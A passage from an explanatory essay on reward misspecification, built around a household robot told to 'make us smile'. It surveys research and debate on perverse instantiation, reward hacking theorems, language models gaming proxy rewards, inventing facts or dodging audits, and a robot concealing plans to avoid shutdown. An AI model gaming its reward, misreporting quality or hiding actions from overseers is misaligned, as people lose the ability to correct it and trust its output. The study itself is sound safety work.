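where $\mu$ (mu) is the mean score of a response and $\sigma$ (sigma) is the spread of its scores. Doubling every mean and every spread leaves this fraction unchanged, so the same comparisons fit both versions equally well. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by adding rough quality labels, such as good, normal and bad.

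Some apparent disagreement between people may come from individuals giving inconsistent answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a rater who scores the same correct explanation at 89 one time and 15 another, and suggests that the rater may have no stable preference. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts that raters had labelled as hateful or merely offensive, and found that training on the majority's label made a classifier overconfident about the disputed posts. It offers as a hypothesis that reward models have the same fault, and acknowledges that a two-to-one split could mean that one rater misread the post. Asking the same people again would help to separate changeable answers from lasting disagreements, and would be easy in a household of five.

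Another approach is to adapt to each user instead of looking for one answer that suits everyone. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) aims to do this after learning from an anonymous crowd. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), developers had not yet applied methods of this kind to widely available models, and a single model can only be pluralistic up to a point. Personalisation suits a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, but the household robot plays one song to everyone in the room. Even if the robot had exact data on what each of the five people liked, the programmer would still have to choose between the total, the median and the minimum.

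## Why optimising a literal measure can defeat its purpose

The household robot has a complete reward function once the programmer has chosen a detector, a way of measuring smiles and a rule for combining the measurements. Even if each choice looks sensible, training pushes the robot towards whatever earns the most reward, which may be something nobody in the family had in mind. The result could be a disaster, a nuisance or a pleasant surprise, depending on how far the highest-scoring behaviour is from what the family wanted and whether the robot can do it.

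### From smiling to happiness

Bostrom's example involves a machine powerful enough to do almost anything. In a 2014 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher recounts how Bostrom tries three goals in turn and finds a way for each to go wrong.

| Goal | How the machine meets it |
|---|---|
| "Make us smile" | It paralyses people's facial muscles so that they beam permanently |
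| "Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles" | It constantly stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles |
| "Make us happy" | It implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leaves them on |

The second goal rules out one method, so the machine acts one step further back along the nerves, which the wording doesn't forbid. The third goal replaces smiles with the thing they were a sign of, but a sufficiently powerful machine can produce pleasure directly too. Bostrom calls all three outcomes perverse instantiation, which he defines as an AI meeting its final goal in a way that goes against what its programmers intended.

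Danaher explains why programmers might not anticipate this. Someone who hears "make us smile" thinks of jokes, because habit and common sense filter out surgery before it comes to mind. A machine that searches for high-scoring actions may have no such filter, and paralysing facial muscles is a more efficient way to produce smiles than thinking up jokes.

Wolf-Brenner (2021), in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, considers Bostrom's definition too vague. If a vegetarian asks for a sandwich without mentioning their diet and gets ham and cheese, he argues, the cook hasn't violated their intentions. He also points out that people use AI partly because it finds solutions they haven't thought of. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game surprised even its makers. They can't have intended a move they had never thought of, so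 a strict reading of the definition would count one of AI's most admired successes as a perverse instantiation.

This is less of a problem if the intended goal includes what people would say about cases they haven't considered. AlphaGo's makers wanted it to win by the rules, and move 37 helped it do so. Nobody who asked for smiles would accept paralysed faces once they saw them. Wolf-Brenner also argues that whoever wrote the goal is at fault, not the machine, which seems right, but assigning blame wouldn't undo the harm to the people paralysed.

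### Four premises

The same argument can apply to much weaker machines. It has four premises:

1. The reward function encodes one reading of the instruction.
2. The behaviour that earns the most reward under this reading is far from the intended goal.
3. The agent can carry out that behaviour.
4. The agent pursues it.

If all four are true, the agent will do something people didn't want, and do it thoroughly. The fourth raises the separate question of whether a system that understood the instruction would still pursue the literal maximum.

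The first premise is true of any reward function, because the code has to return a number in every case. Even if designers write the code carefully, they can't check that it scores every possible behaviour as they intended. Wolf-Brenner imagines a simulated mouse that has three actions and can chain up to ten of them, which already allows 88,572 different sequences. Some errors will therefore probably remain, so what matters is how much harm they do.

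Yudkowsky, whom Danaher quotes, thinks even small errors would be ruinous. He compares a goal that is 90 per cent right to his phone number with one of its ten digits wrong, which doesn't reach someone who is 90 per cent similar to him. But many things tolerate small errors, such as a cake with a little too much flour. Whether a reward function does too depends on the second premise, and several mathematical results help to answer that question.

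### When a proxy is completely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, apply a very strict standard. They compare how a proxy ranks policies with how the true reward ranks them, where the true reward represents the intended goal. The two are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

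where $J$ is the expected return. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

One example is a robot that earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans. The numbers below are for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Example of a disagreement |
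|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

If all three rooms matter equally, a proxy that leaves out the kitchen does no harm, but one that leaves out both the kitchen and the bedroom does. A proxy that values the rooms equally is safe if the kitchen is actually worth 2, but not if it is worth 3. Small changes in what people care about can therefore make a safe proxy unsafe, even with only three rooms.

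The safe cases also depend on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. If it can decide by coin toss, then under a proxy of 1, 1, 0, cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen earns nothing. Under the true reward, the attic plan earns 0.5 and the kitchen plan earns 1, so the proxy is now hackable. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can follow any stochastic policy (one that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward gives every policy the same return. A proxy that gives every policy the same return can't teach the agent anything.

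The proof relies on the way returns add up. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

The policy determines only the visit counts $F^\pi$, and the reward function $R$ determines only the reward for each visit, so the return is linear in the visit counts. If the robot tosses a fair coin at the start of the evening to choose between two plans, its visit counts are the average of the two plans' counts, and its expected return is the average of their returns.

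Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on which evening is best and which is worst, and the programmer rescales both so that the best scores 1 and the worst scores 0. An evening of posing for photographs scores 0.52 on the proxy but 0.50 on the true reward. The robot could also toss a weighted coin that gives the best evening 51 per cent of the time and the worst evening otherwise. Because returns are linear, this gamble scores 0.51 on both measures, so the photographs are better than the gamble according to the proxy but worse according to the true reward. A similar gamble exists however small the difference is, so an unhackable proxy must give every policy exactly the same rescaled score as the true reward does.

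A robot that remembers the coin toss all evening bases its actions on more than the current state. Skalse and colleagues use a longer argument to extend the result to policies that depend only on the current state. They also show that it holds if the agent considers only policies with nearly the highest proxy return, or only policies with almost no randomness. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies. If the robot could choose only from ten fixed plans, and at least two had different visit counts, there would always be some unhackable proxy that was neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking.

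The theorem rules out complete safety for nearly all proxies, but it doesn't show that hacking them does much harm. In the photograph example, the proxy's mistake causes a loss of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and under the theorem that loss counts the same as a catastrophe. The theorem therefore doesn't support the comparison with a phone number.

### Well-being left out of the reward

The loss can be much larger when a reward leaves out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people value several attributes, such as smiles and well-being, but a robot's reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

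Suppose the household robot divides 10 units of time and effort between smiles, $s$, and well-being, $w$. The true value to the family is $\sqrt{s} + \sqrt{w}$, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The robot's reward is only $s$.

| Smiles, well-being | Units used | Robot's reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 9, 1 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 10, 0 | 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
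| 5, 5 | 10 | 5 | 4.5 |

At first, the robot puts unused units into smiles, and the true value doubles from 2 to 4. When no unused units are left, it can gain another smile only by taking the last unit from well-being. That raises the value of smiles by about 0.16 but lowers the value of well-being by 1. The robot's reward rises from 9 to 10, so anyone watching only the reward would think the robot was still improving.

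Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a recommender system, a program that chooses which posts or videos to show people. Its users and designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. When the system optimised any two of these, the total value of all four eventually fell below its starting level.

In the ten-unit example, the family is still better off at the end, with a true value of 3.2, than at the start, with 2, because well-being can't fall below zero. Suppose it can, and each unit below zero lowers the true value by 1 and gives the robot one more unit to use for smiles. At a well-being of −5, the robot produces 15 units of smiles, and the true value is $\sqrt{15} - 5$, or about −1.1. At −100, the true value is about −90, and the robot's reward is still rising.

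Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. Their main condition is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If that is true, and an attribute missing from the reward can fall low enough, then fully optimising the reward will eventually push the true value below any given level. This applies to every reward that increases with the attributes it includes but omits at least one, and to every method of optimising it.

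The theorem depends on the assumption that everything competes for the same resources. A good joke can produce both smiles and well-being, so a robot with good jokes left to tell may have no reason to take anything away from the family. The theorem describes what happens once such opportunities run out. A household robot that talks and plays music for an hour may never reach that point, though Bostrom's machine would reach it quickly.

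### Rewarding a promising sign

A reward function that leaves nothing out can still go badly wrong if it also rewards intermediate steps. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they want because of what they lead to. Their example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0. The instrumental state has a reward of −1 but leads to the terminal goal, which has a large reward, $M$. The agent then returns to the common state and usually spends a long time there before it can reach the instrumental state again.

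For the household, the common state could be an ordinary evening. The instrumental state, with a reward of −1, could be an evening of small talk with a new neighbour, when everyone smiles politely but would slightly rather be doing something else. The terminal goal, with a reward of 100, could be an evening of real enjoyment with the same neighbour, now a friend. If the robot takes 100 ordinary evenings on average to find a new neighbour to invite, a full cycle lasts 102 evenings and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per evening. The worst policy is to find a neighbour and repeat the small talk for ever, which earns −1 every evening.

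Now suppose the programmer values smiles as signs of happiness and sets the reward for small talk at 5, a twentieth of the reward for real enjoyment. The other two rewards stay the same.

| Policy | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Let small talk lead to friendship | **0.97** | 1.03 |
| Repeat the small talk for ever | −1 | **5** |

A robot that maximises the proxy chooses the worst policy. Any reward for small talk above about 0.99 would have the same effect. The error matters, though it is small compared with 100, because the robot can collect the reward for small talk every evening but the reward for friendship only once in 102 evenings.

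Marklund and colleagues identify two features of an environment that make this failure likely: some states have a high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and some promising states have a low reward in themselves but the agent can visit them often. Smiles could easily fit this pattern, since getting a polite smile every evening is much easier than making someone a new friend.

A robot could also learn this mistake from people's choices. Someone comparing two short clips of an evening may prefer the one that ends with a promising conversation because they imagine what happens next. The usual method of learning rewards assumes the choice depends only on the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps that connect all the states, the learned reward for each state equals its value (how much reward people expect to follow) plus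 a constant. In the three-state example, if $M$ is large enough, an agent that maximises this learned reward stays in the instrumental state forever.

Marklund and colleagues point to a similar failure in 2018, when researchers trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to collecting a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. If the therapist earned reward each time a patient resisted the urge for a minute, it might repeat that exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient would no longer need the exercise.

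The robot in the example earns the bonus again every evening for being in the same promising state. The potentials described by Ng and colleagues avoid this problem, because staying at the small-talk stage would earn no further bonus.

Marklund and colleagues prove their main result only for the three-state example, and say that their definition of mixing up means and ends is probably too restrictive for real settings. The example still shows that a small error in a reward function can lead to the worst possible outcome, so Yudkowsky's comparison is sometimes right. The ten-unit example shows that a reward with a larger error, ignoring well-being entirely, can nevertheless leave people better off.

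### Whether agents find the bad policies

All these results concern what could happen if an agent considered every policy or optimised its reward completely. A real agent tries only some of the possibilities and may never find the harmful ones. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts some disagreements between the proxy and true rewards that are harmless in practice. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but it won't do so by accident during training.

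An agent that searches harder is therefore more likely to exploit a flaw in its reward function. Suppose one evening plan in a thousand has a very high smile score for a bad reason, such as a photograph that never ends. A robot that tries ten plans at random and picks the highest-scoring one has about a 1 per cent chance of choosing such a plan, while a robot with the same reward function that tries 10,000 is almost certain to choose one.

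*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines this effect as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If exceptionally good evenings are more common than exceptionally large errors in the measure, very high scores come mainly from real quality, and harder optimisation remains useful. As large errors become more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

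Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. It also cites 2025 work on choosing the best of several outputs, in which the true reward could rise steadily, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies imperfect rewards on the basis that some errors can even help training.

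Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents of varying capability on nine flawed rewards, in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak and blood glucose control. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell suddenly when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

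In one traffic simulation, the intended goal was a short average commute, but the agent earned reward for a high average speed. Smaller neural networks merged the car they controlled onto the motorway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway then drove faster, which raised the average speed, but the stopped car never reached its destination, which raised the average commute.

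Checking beforehand that the proxy correlated with the true reward would not have been enough to prevent this kind of failure. Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the two rewards in most of the cases they examined, even where hacking occurred. Likewise, the household robot's smile scores could match the family's enjoyment for months and then stop matching after an upgrade.

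In the other four cases, the flawed reward didn't become more harmful as agents grew more capable. In the Atari game, agents rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also earned more points, because they lived long enough to pass more checkpoints. The five failures also depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. The researchers counted this as a failure because they took the viewpoint of a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment, but another patient might have considered it a success.

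Later experiments have mostly used language models. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), an influential study by Gao and colleagues in 2023 used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgements and trained language models on a proxy for it. The gold score rose and then fell as the models moved further from their original behaviour.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found this pattern with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent. The gold score then declined while the proxy score rose to 72 per cent. The loss was fairly small, with the gold score averaging 28.2 per cent over steps 400 to 600. But on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

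The damage was greater in *Better Call Reward* (2026), a smaller experiment on legal reasoning. Training reduced accuracy on 320 test questions by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. But its answers became longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

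The true score can level off instead of falling while the proxy score keeps rising. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found this in models they trained from three families. Between 41 and 66 per cent of the proxy gain had no matching gain in quality. They used two proxies that didn't check facts. One favoured confident details, and models trained on it invented facts about things that don't exist in at least 97 per cent of tests. The other favoured a show of diligence, and models trained on it avoided answering 67 to 98 per cent of factual questions.

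In most of these experiments, the "gold" score comes from a model or a rubric. A falling gold score therefore shows that two measures have diverged, and people might not agree with either. The accuracy figures from the legal experiment are more direct evidence, because each answer was either right or wrong.

It is unclear whether larger language models are more prone to these failures. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards, but also a study in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that work with images as well as text, and found that both larger models and better rewards reduced hacking, though the best combination still had a hacking rate of 11.9 per cent. A larger model may be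 better at finding flaws in a reward, but it may also be better at the real task and so rely less on those flaws.

### Stopping short of the maximum

If the harm comes from optimising too far, designers can optimise less. They could have stopped training the medical model in *Rubric Dropout* at step 240, for example, and kept most of the benefit. But it is hard to know when to stop, since the proxy score was still rising at that step and only the gold score showed a change. A household would have to keep asking people whether they were enjoying themselves, and stop training when their answers got worse.

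A quantiliser, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, limits optimisation by choosing at random from the highest-scoring few per cent of policies instead of always choosing the top one. Suppose the household robot has 10,000 plans, and the ten with the highest scores all involve endless photographs. An ordinary maximiser would always choose one of those ten. A robot choosing at random from the top 1 per cent would do so 10 per cent of the time, and from the top 10 per cent, only 1 per cent of the time. The drawbacks are that the robot would also choose ordinary evenings more often and that some risk would remain.

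The programmer could also set a target, such as ten minutes of smiling, after which more smiling earns the robot no further reward. Bostrom doubts that this would restrain a very capable machine. It could never be completely certain that it had reached the target, so it might keep using resources to make sure. If the programmer told it to stop once it was 95 per cent sure, it might still reach that level of certainty in a way nobody would choose. Danaher does not know what to make of these possibilities. For a household robot, a target would at least remove the incentive to make people pose for six hours instead of ten minutes.

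Another approach is to limit the robot's effects on everything the reward doesn't mention. In the ten-unit example, a robot that had to keep well-being at 1 would stop at nine units of smiles, where the true value is 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the omitted attributes stay constant and the reward values the others correctly, any increase in reward also increases the true value. But it is hard to get a robot to preserve things that nobody has listed. In *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, a commenter suggested asking for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world". This would work if the machine could identify what counts as disturbing the world, but a programmer would still have to turn that phrase into code.

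People can also change the reward while the robot is working. When the robot reaches nine units of smiles and one of well-being, the next unit of well-being is worth more than the next unit of smiles, so the family could start rewarding well-being instead. If they stopped the robot at five units of each, they would reach the best possible value, about 4.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated changes can guarantee improvement, but only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react, and doesn't interfere with their ability to change its reward.

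Repeated corrections to a measure may not keep up with current systems. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly updated a proxy that had learned only from numerical scores. Each update realigned it with the expert model it was meant to imitate, but the language model over-optimised it again within 200 training steps. A proxy that had also learned from the expert's written feedback lasted longer. Wang and colleagues found that frequent audits reduced score gains that didn't reflect better quality, but also saw a first sign that models learn to stay just below the threshold of a targeted audit.

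*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited, even a small amount of information is enough for some proxy to improve on the current situation. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law, but the law doesn't specify how capable a household robot can safely be.

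Limits also rule out some good solutions. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have played move 37, so a rule that kept it close to human play could have prevented the move. AlphaGo didn't need such a rule because it was rewarded for winning, which was what its makers wanted. The household robot's reward is only a proxy for what the family wants, so they might reasonably give up a few unusually good jokes to avoid an evening of constant photographs.

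## Whether a system that understands the instruction would follow its intended meaning

A robot told to make a family smile that keeps them posing for photographs may or may not understand what they meant. The program that steered the boat round the lagoon didn't, because it couldn't have learned from its training what a race is for. Current language models can explain why nobody would want an evening of photographs. People have argued for more than a decade about whether a machine with that much understanding would act on it.

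### Three places where the meaning can sit

The intended meaning of "make us smile" could be in the reward function, in what the robot knows, or in what drives its choices. If it is in one of these, it may still be missing from the others.

| Place | In the household robot | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | `smile_score` and the rule for adding up scores | Read the code or test it on examples |
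| Knowledge of the world | The robot's prediction of what the family would say about a plan | Ask the robot, if it answers honestly |
| What drives its choices | Whatever makes it pick one plan over another | Watch what it does when smiles and wishes conflict |

Suppose the robot can predict two things about any plan: how much smiling it will produce, and the chance that the family would object if someone described it to them beforehand. An evening of photographs scores 100 for smiles, with a 99 per cent chance of an objection. An evening of jokes scores 40, with a 2 per cent chance. Here are two ways to choose:

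```
plan = max(plans, key=smiles)
plan = max([p for p in plans if objection(p) < 0.1], key=smiles)
```

The robot given the first line chooses the photographs and the robot given the second chooses the jokes, although both know the same things about the family. The first robot can still use its knowledge of the objection. If the family would switch it off on finding out, it would lose smiles, so it has a reason to keep them from finding out.

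Most of the dispute is about whether a clever machine would supply the second line unprompted, how hard that line is for people to write, and whether training can produce something equivalent in a system that has no such lines of code.

### Loosemore's contradiction

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore doubts that a machine could be clever enough to be dangerous and still ignore people's objections to what it is doing. His main example is a nanny-like machine that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had described such a machine in the *New Yorker* in 2012.

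Loosemore's argument rests on the machine's knowledge that its reasoning is fallible, not on morality. An unstoppable machine would know that its abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short, sometimes at a point that changes the answer. Its programmers now tell it that the drip is plainly the result of a design error. To go ahead, the machine must treat its conclusion as beyond question while knowing that its conclusions are often wrong. Loosemore calls this the doctrine of logical infallibility. He adds that a machine that ignored such strong evidence once would probably have done so throughout its development, and asks how it could then have become superintelligent.

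One early reader of Loosemore's paper replied by describing a machine whose code defines benevolence by a rule called B001. The machine may discover that people mean something else by the word, B002, but the reader asked why a machine built to maximise B001 would switch. Loosemore answered that this only repeated the story his paper had set out to refute.

The reader seems to be right about machines like the first robot. The family's protest is evidence that they won't enjoy the photographs, but the first line of code uses only the belief that the photographs will produce the most smiles, and the protest isn't evidence against that. The robot could doubt everything Loosemore lists, correct every mistake it found, and still choose the photographs.

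Loosemore makes a stronger case when he proposes checking code that would stop the machine whenever its plans conflict with what the programmers now say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why the machine wouldn't check with them first. In his view, Yudkowsky had assumed that efficiency takes priority over the check, but a designer could simply reverse that order.

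The two of them were describing different designs. One maximises satisfaction, which rewiring people would raise. The other, the second line of code, only rejects plans the family would object to. Its programmer still has to decide whether to use the family's opinion from before or after the plan is carried out. People would object to rewiring beforehand and approve of it afterwards, so a check that predicts their later opinion would let it through.

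Loosemore favours designs in which thousands of weak constraints influence every decision, as he thinks they do in the brain, over designs that depend on a single check. He counts about seven billion working examples of this kind of intelligence, all of them human, and none of the logic-based kind that the frightening stories assume. In later discussion he argued that a terrible plan would get through only if a great many constraints failed independently. That would be rare. If ten independent checks each miss one bad plan in ten, all ten miss the same plan once in ten billion. But constraints learned from the same experience can fail on the same plans. If nothing in training resembled a molecular smiley face, all ten may miss it. A critic also pointed out that people have all these constraints, and some have still argued for forced sterilisation and human extinction.

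### Knowing without being moved

Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's non-profit, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013. He argued that programmers write the goal while the machine is still too simple to understand them, so they have to describe what they want through signs that they hope go with it. The machine may later understand their meaning better than they do, but by then it judges every possible change to itself, including a change of goal, by the goal it already has. It would therefore have no reason to rewrite itself to serve what the programmers meant, even though it could.

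MIRI's research agenda offers a human parallel. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction understand the process that shaped their desires, but they don't adopt its aim or conclude that contraception is wrong.

Bensinger also explains why a machine might become clever without becoming well-intentioned. Failed predictions and plans correct a machine that reasons badly, but nothing comparable corrects one whose goal is slightly wrong, because its plans succeed by its own standard.

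Bensinger accepts that the problem would be solved if programmers found code that made a machine care about their true intentions. He and Loosemore therefore disagree partly about how hard this is. Loosemore thinks the check is routine engineering, whereas Bensinger thinks "what the programmers meant" could turn out to be thousands of separate problems. In 2013 nobody knew how to write the function `objection`.

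A 2022 column in Quanta Magazine lists what someone has to believe to reach Bostrom's conclusion about paperclips: that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, that people could give a superintelligent machine any goal, and that the machine would do anything to achieve it. Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring requires only the weaker belief that a system can know about a wish without being influenced by it, as the first robot does.

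### Admirable people, now dead

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) argues that understanding ethics as people now understand it is among the easier problems facing AI. Bostrom stressed that moral words are far from the basic operations of a programming language. Davis replies that the same is true of computer vision, which Bostrom assumes researchers will solve. He also points out that Bostrom's machine is a master manipulator, and nobody can manipulate people well without knowing what they consider moral. Davis finds it hard to see the technical difficulty in getting a machine that understands human morality to comply with it.

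Davis then proposes a minimum standard. The programmers choose a group of admirable people who are now dead, and the machine, which has read their biographies, must do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead because a machine could change the minds of living people. Under this standard, the later approval of the rewired programmers would not count. Davis doesn't want the machine to look for a better morality of its own, and says he would feel safer with the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

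Davis's standard would stop the household robot from paralysing faces and probably from using the euphoria drug. It might well allow a photograph every thirty seconds, because Charles Darwin would have found that tiresome but perhaps not seriously wrong. Davis intended the standard only as a backstop, so other parts of the design have to handle most of "make us smile". The machine also has to estimate what the dead would have said about things they never imagined, and it could get this wrong even though it can't corrupt their opinions.

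The weak step in Davis's argument is from understanding an instruction to complying with it. Davis treats this step as easy, but Bensinger thinks it is missing. Davis does show that Bostrom can't assume a machine with superb social understanding and also treat the lack of a moral vocabulary as the main obstacle.

### Petersen's route from coherence to ethics

Bensinger and Davis assume that the machine has a definite goal, whether good or bad. Petersen asks what happens if the goal is too vague to act on and the machine has to complete it. He argues that any complex goal has to be learned, but that learning requires a standard of success. If the machine adjusts its final goal to meet some further standard, that standard was its real final goal, and if it adjusts the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything.

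Petersen's way out is a standard too formal to be a goal itself: coherence, or making beliefs and aims fit together without treating any of them as beyond revision. He then tries to get from coherence to ethics:

1. A coherent agent cooperates with its own future selves. Petersen borrows the case of Hortense, who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays but minds it very much once Tuesday arrives. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, and then has to hire thugs to drag herself there.
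2. Software can copy and redesign itself, so an intelligent program has no sharp line between its future self and its descendants. What links them is a shared purpose.
3. The link also runs backwards. The program's designers aimed it at their purposes, as it aims its successors at its own, so their purposes help to settle what its vague goal is.
4. A paperclip machine can guess why people want paperclips, so it will make useful ones.
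5. Its designer might be a mad scientist, but no sharp line separates her purposes from other people's either. The machine ends up reconciling everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical in this way at about 30 per cent. He lists five claims that he thinks Bostrom already accepts and adds one of his own. If the six were independent and each had an 82 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 30 per cent.

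The third step is the hardest to accept. A machine has a practical reason to make its successors share its goals, because they will then carry them out, but this gives it no reason to serve whoever came before it. Contraception counts against the step too, since people are products of natural selection but do not treat its "purpose" as a guide to what they really want. Petersen also mentions the objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering.

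Petersen also accepts that his argument fails for simple goals that need no learning, and says people would still be in serious trouble in that case. This limit matters for reinforcement learning. "Make us smile" is vague, but `smile_score` returns a number for every picture, so a machine that only maximises that number has no gaps for coherence to fill. The argument applies better to a machine that receives the instruction itself. It may also apply to one that balances many reward signals, which Petersen suggests would be harder to cheat all at once.

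### What GPT-4 changed

When Davis and Bensinger were writing, no machine could work out much of what its owner had left unsaid in an instruction, but OpenAI's GPT-4 later could. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this should make people more optimistic about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from having a function people can use to judge how good an outcome is. A machine might understand values but lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 answers questions about them, and Barnett thought its judgements were approaching those of an average person. People could therefore describe an outcome to one of its successors and treat the reply as an adequate "human value function". For the household robot, such a function would be a working version of `objection`.

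Barnett claims that MIRI's researchers had expected such a function to be hard to obtain. One of his examples is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which imagines a machine that grants wishes by resetting time until the right outcome happens. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the machine can satisfy this by throwing her out. The machine also avoids any future in which the user presses its regret button, but a burning beam kills the user just before they reach the button. Barnett also cites a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares, also of MIRI, showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom flooding a room because it was told to fill a cauldron. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such tasks.

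Yudkowsky begins his reply under Barnett's post by saying that since 1996 he has never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what a person would give a thumbs-up. Barnett had not claimed that MIRI expected machines not to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them. Yudkowsky thinks the complexity of wishes matters at a later stage, because complicated preferences are harder and riskier to put into a machine than simple ones.

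Another participant suggested reconciling the two by having the machine ask a language model what is good. If the model already contains the complicated shape, the machine's preferences need only that short instruction. A critic replied that an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers is just as short. Others thought this comparison unfair, because a stranger is slow and doesn't know the situation, while designers could build a language model into the machine and give it all the machine's information.

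That answer makes the short instruction more useful, but the robot still has to use the model's verdict correctly. If it maximises the verdict, the verdict becomes another proxy, with the same dangers as any other. If it only rejects plans that the model flags, the danger is smaller but remains, because a robot that considers enough plans will probably find a terrible one that the model fails to flag.

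Some replies questioned what it means to say that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without having them. One participant asked what evidence supported the claim, given that training changes how the models behave. Another accepted that current models care about people's wishes, but said the real issue was whether powerful systems would do so robustly, under much stronger optimisation and in unfamiliar situations. He would have considered it progress if nobody could trick a model into misbehaving, even when it had no separate filters on its input or output.

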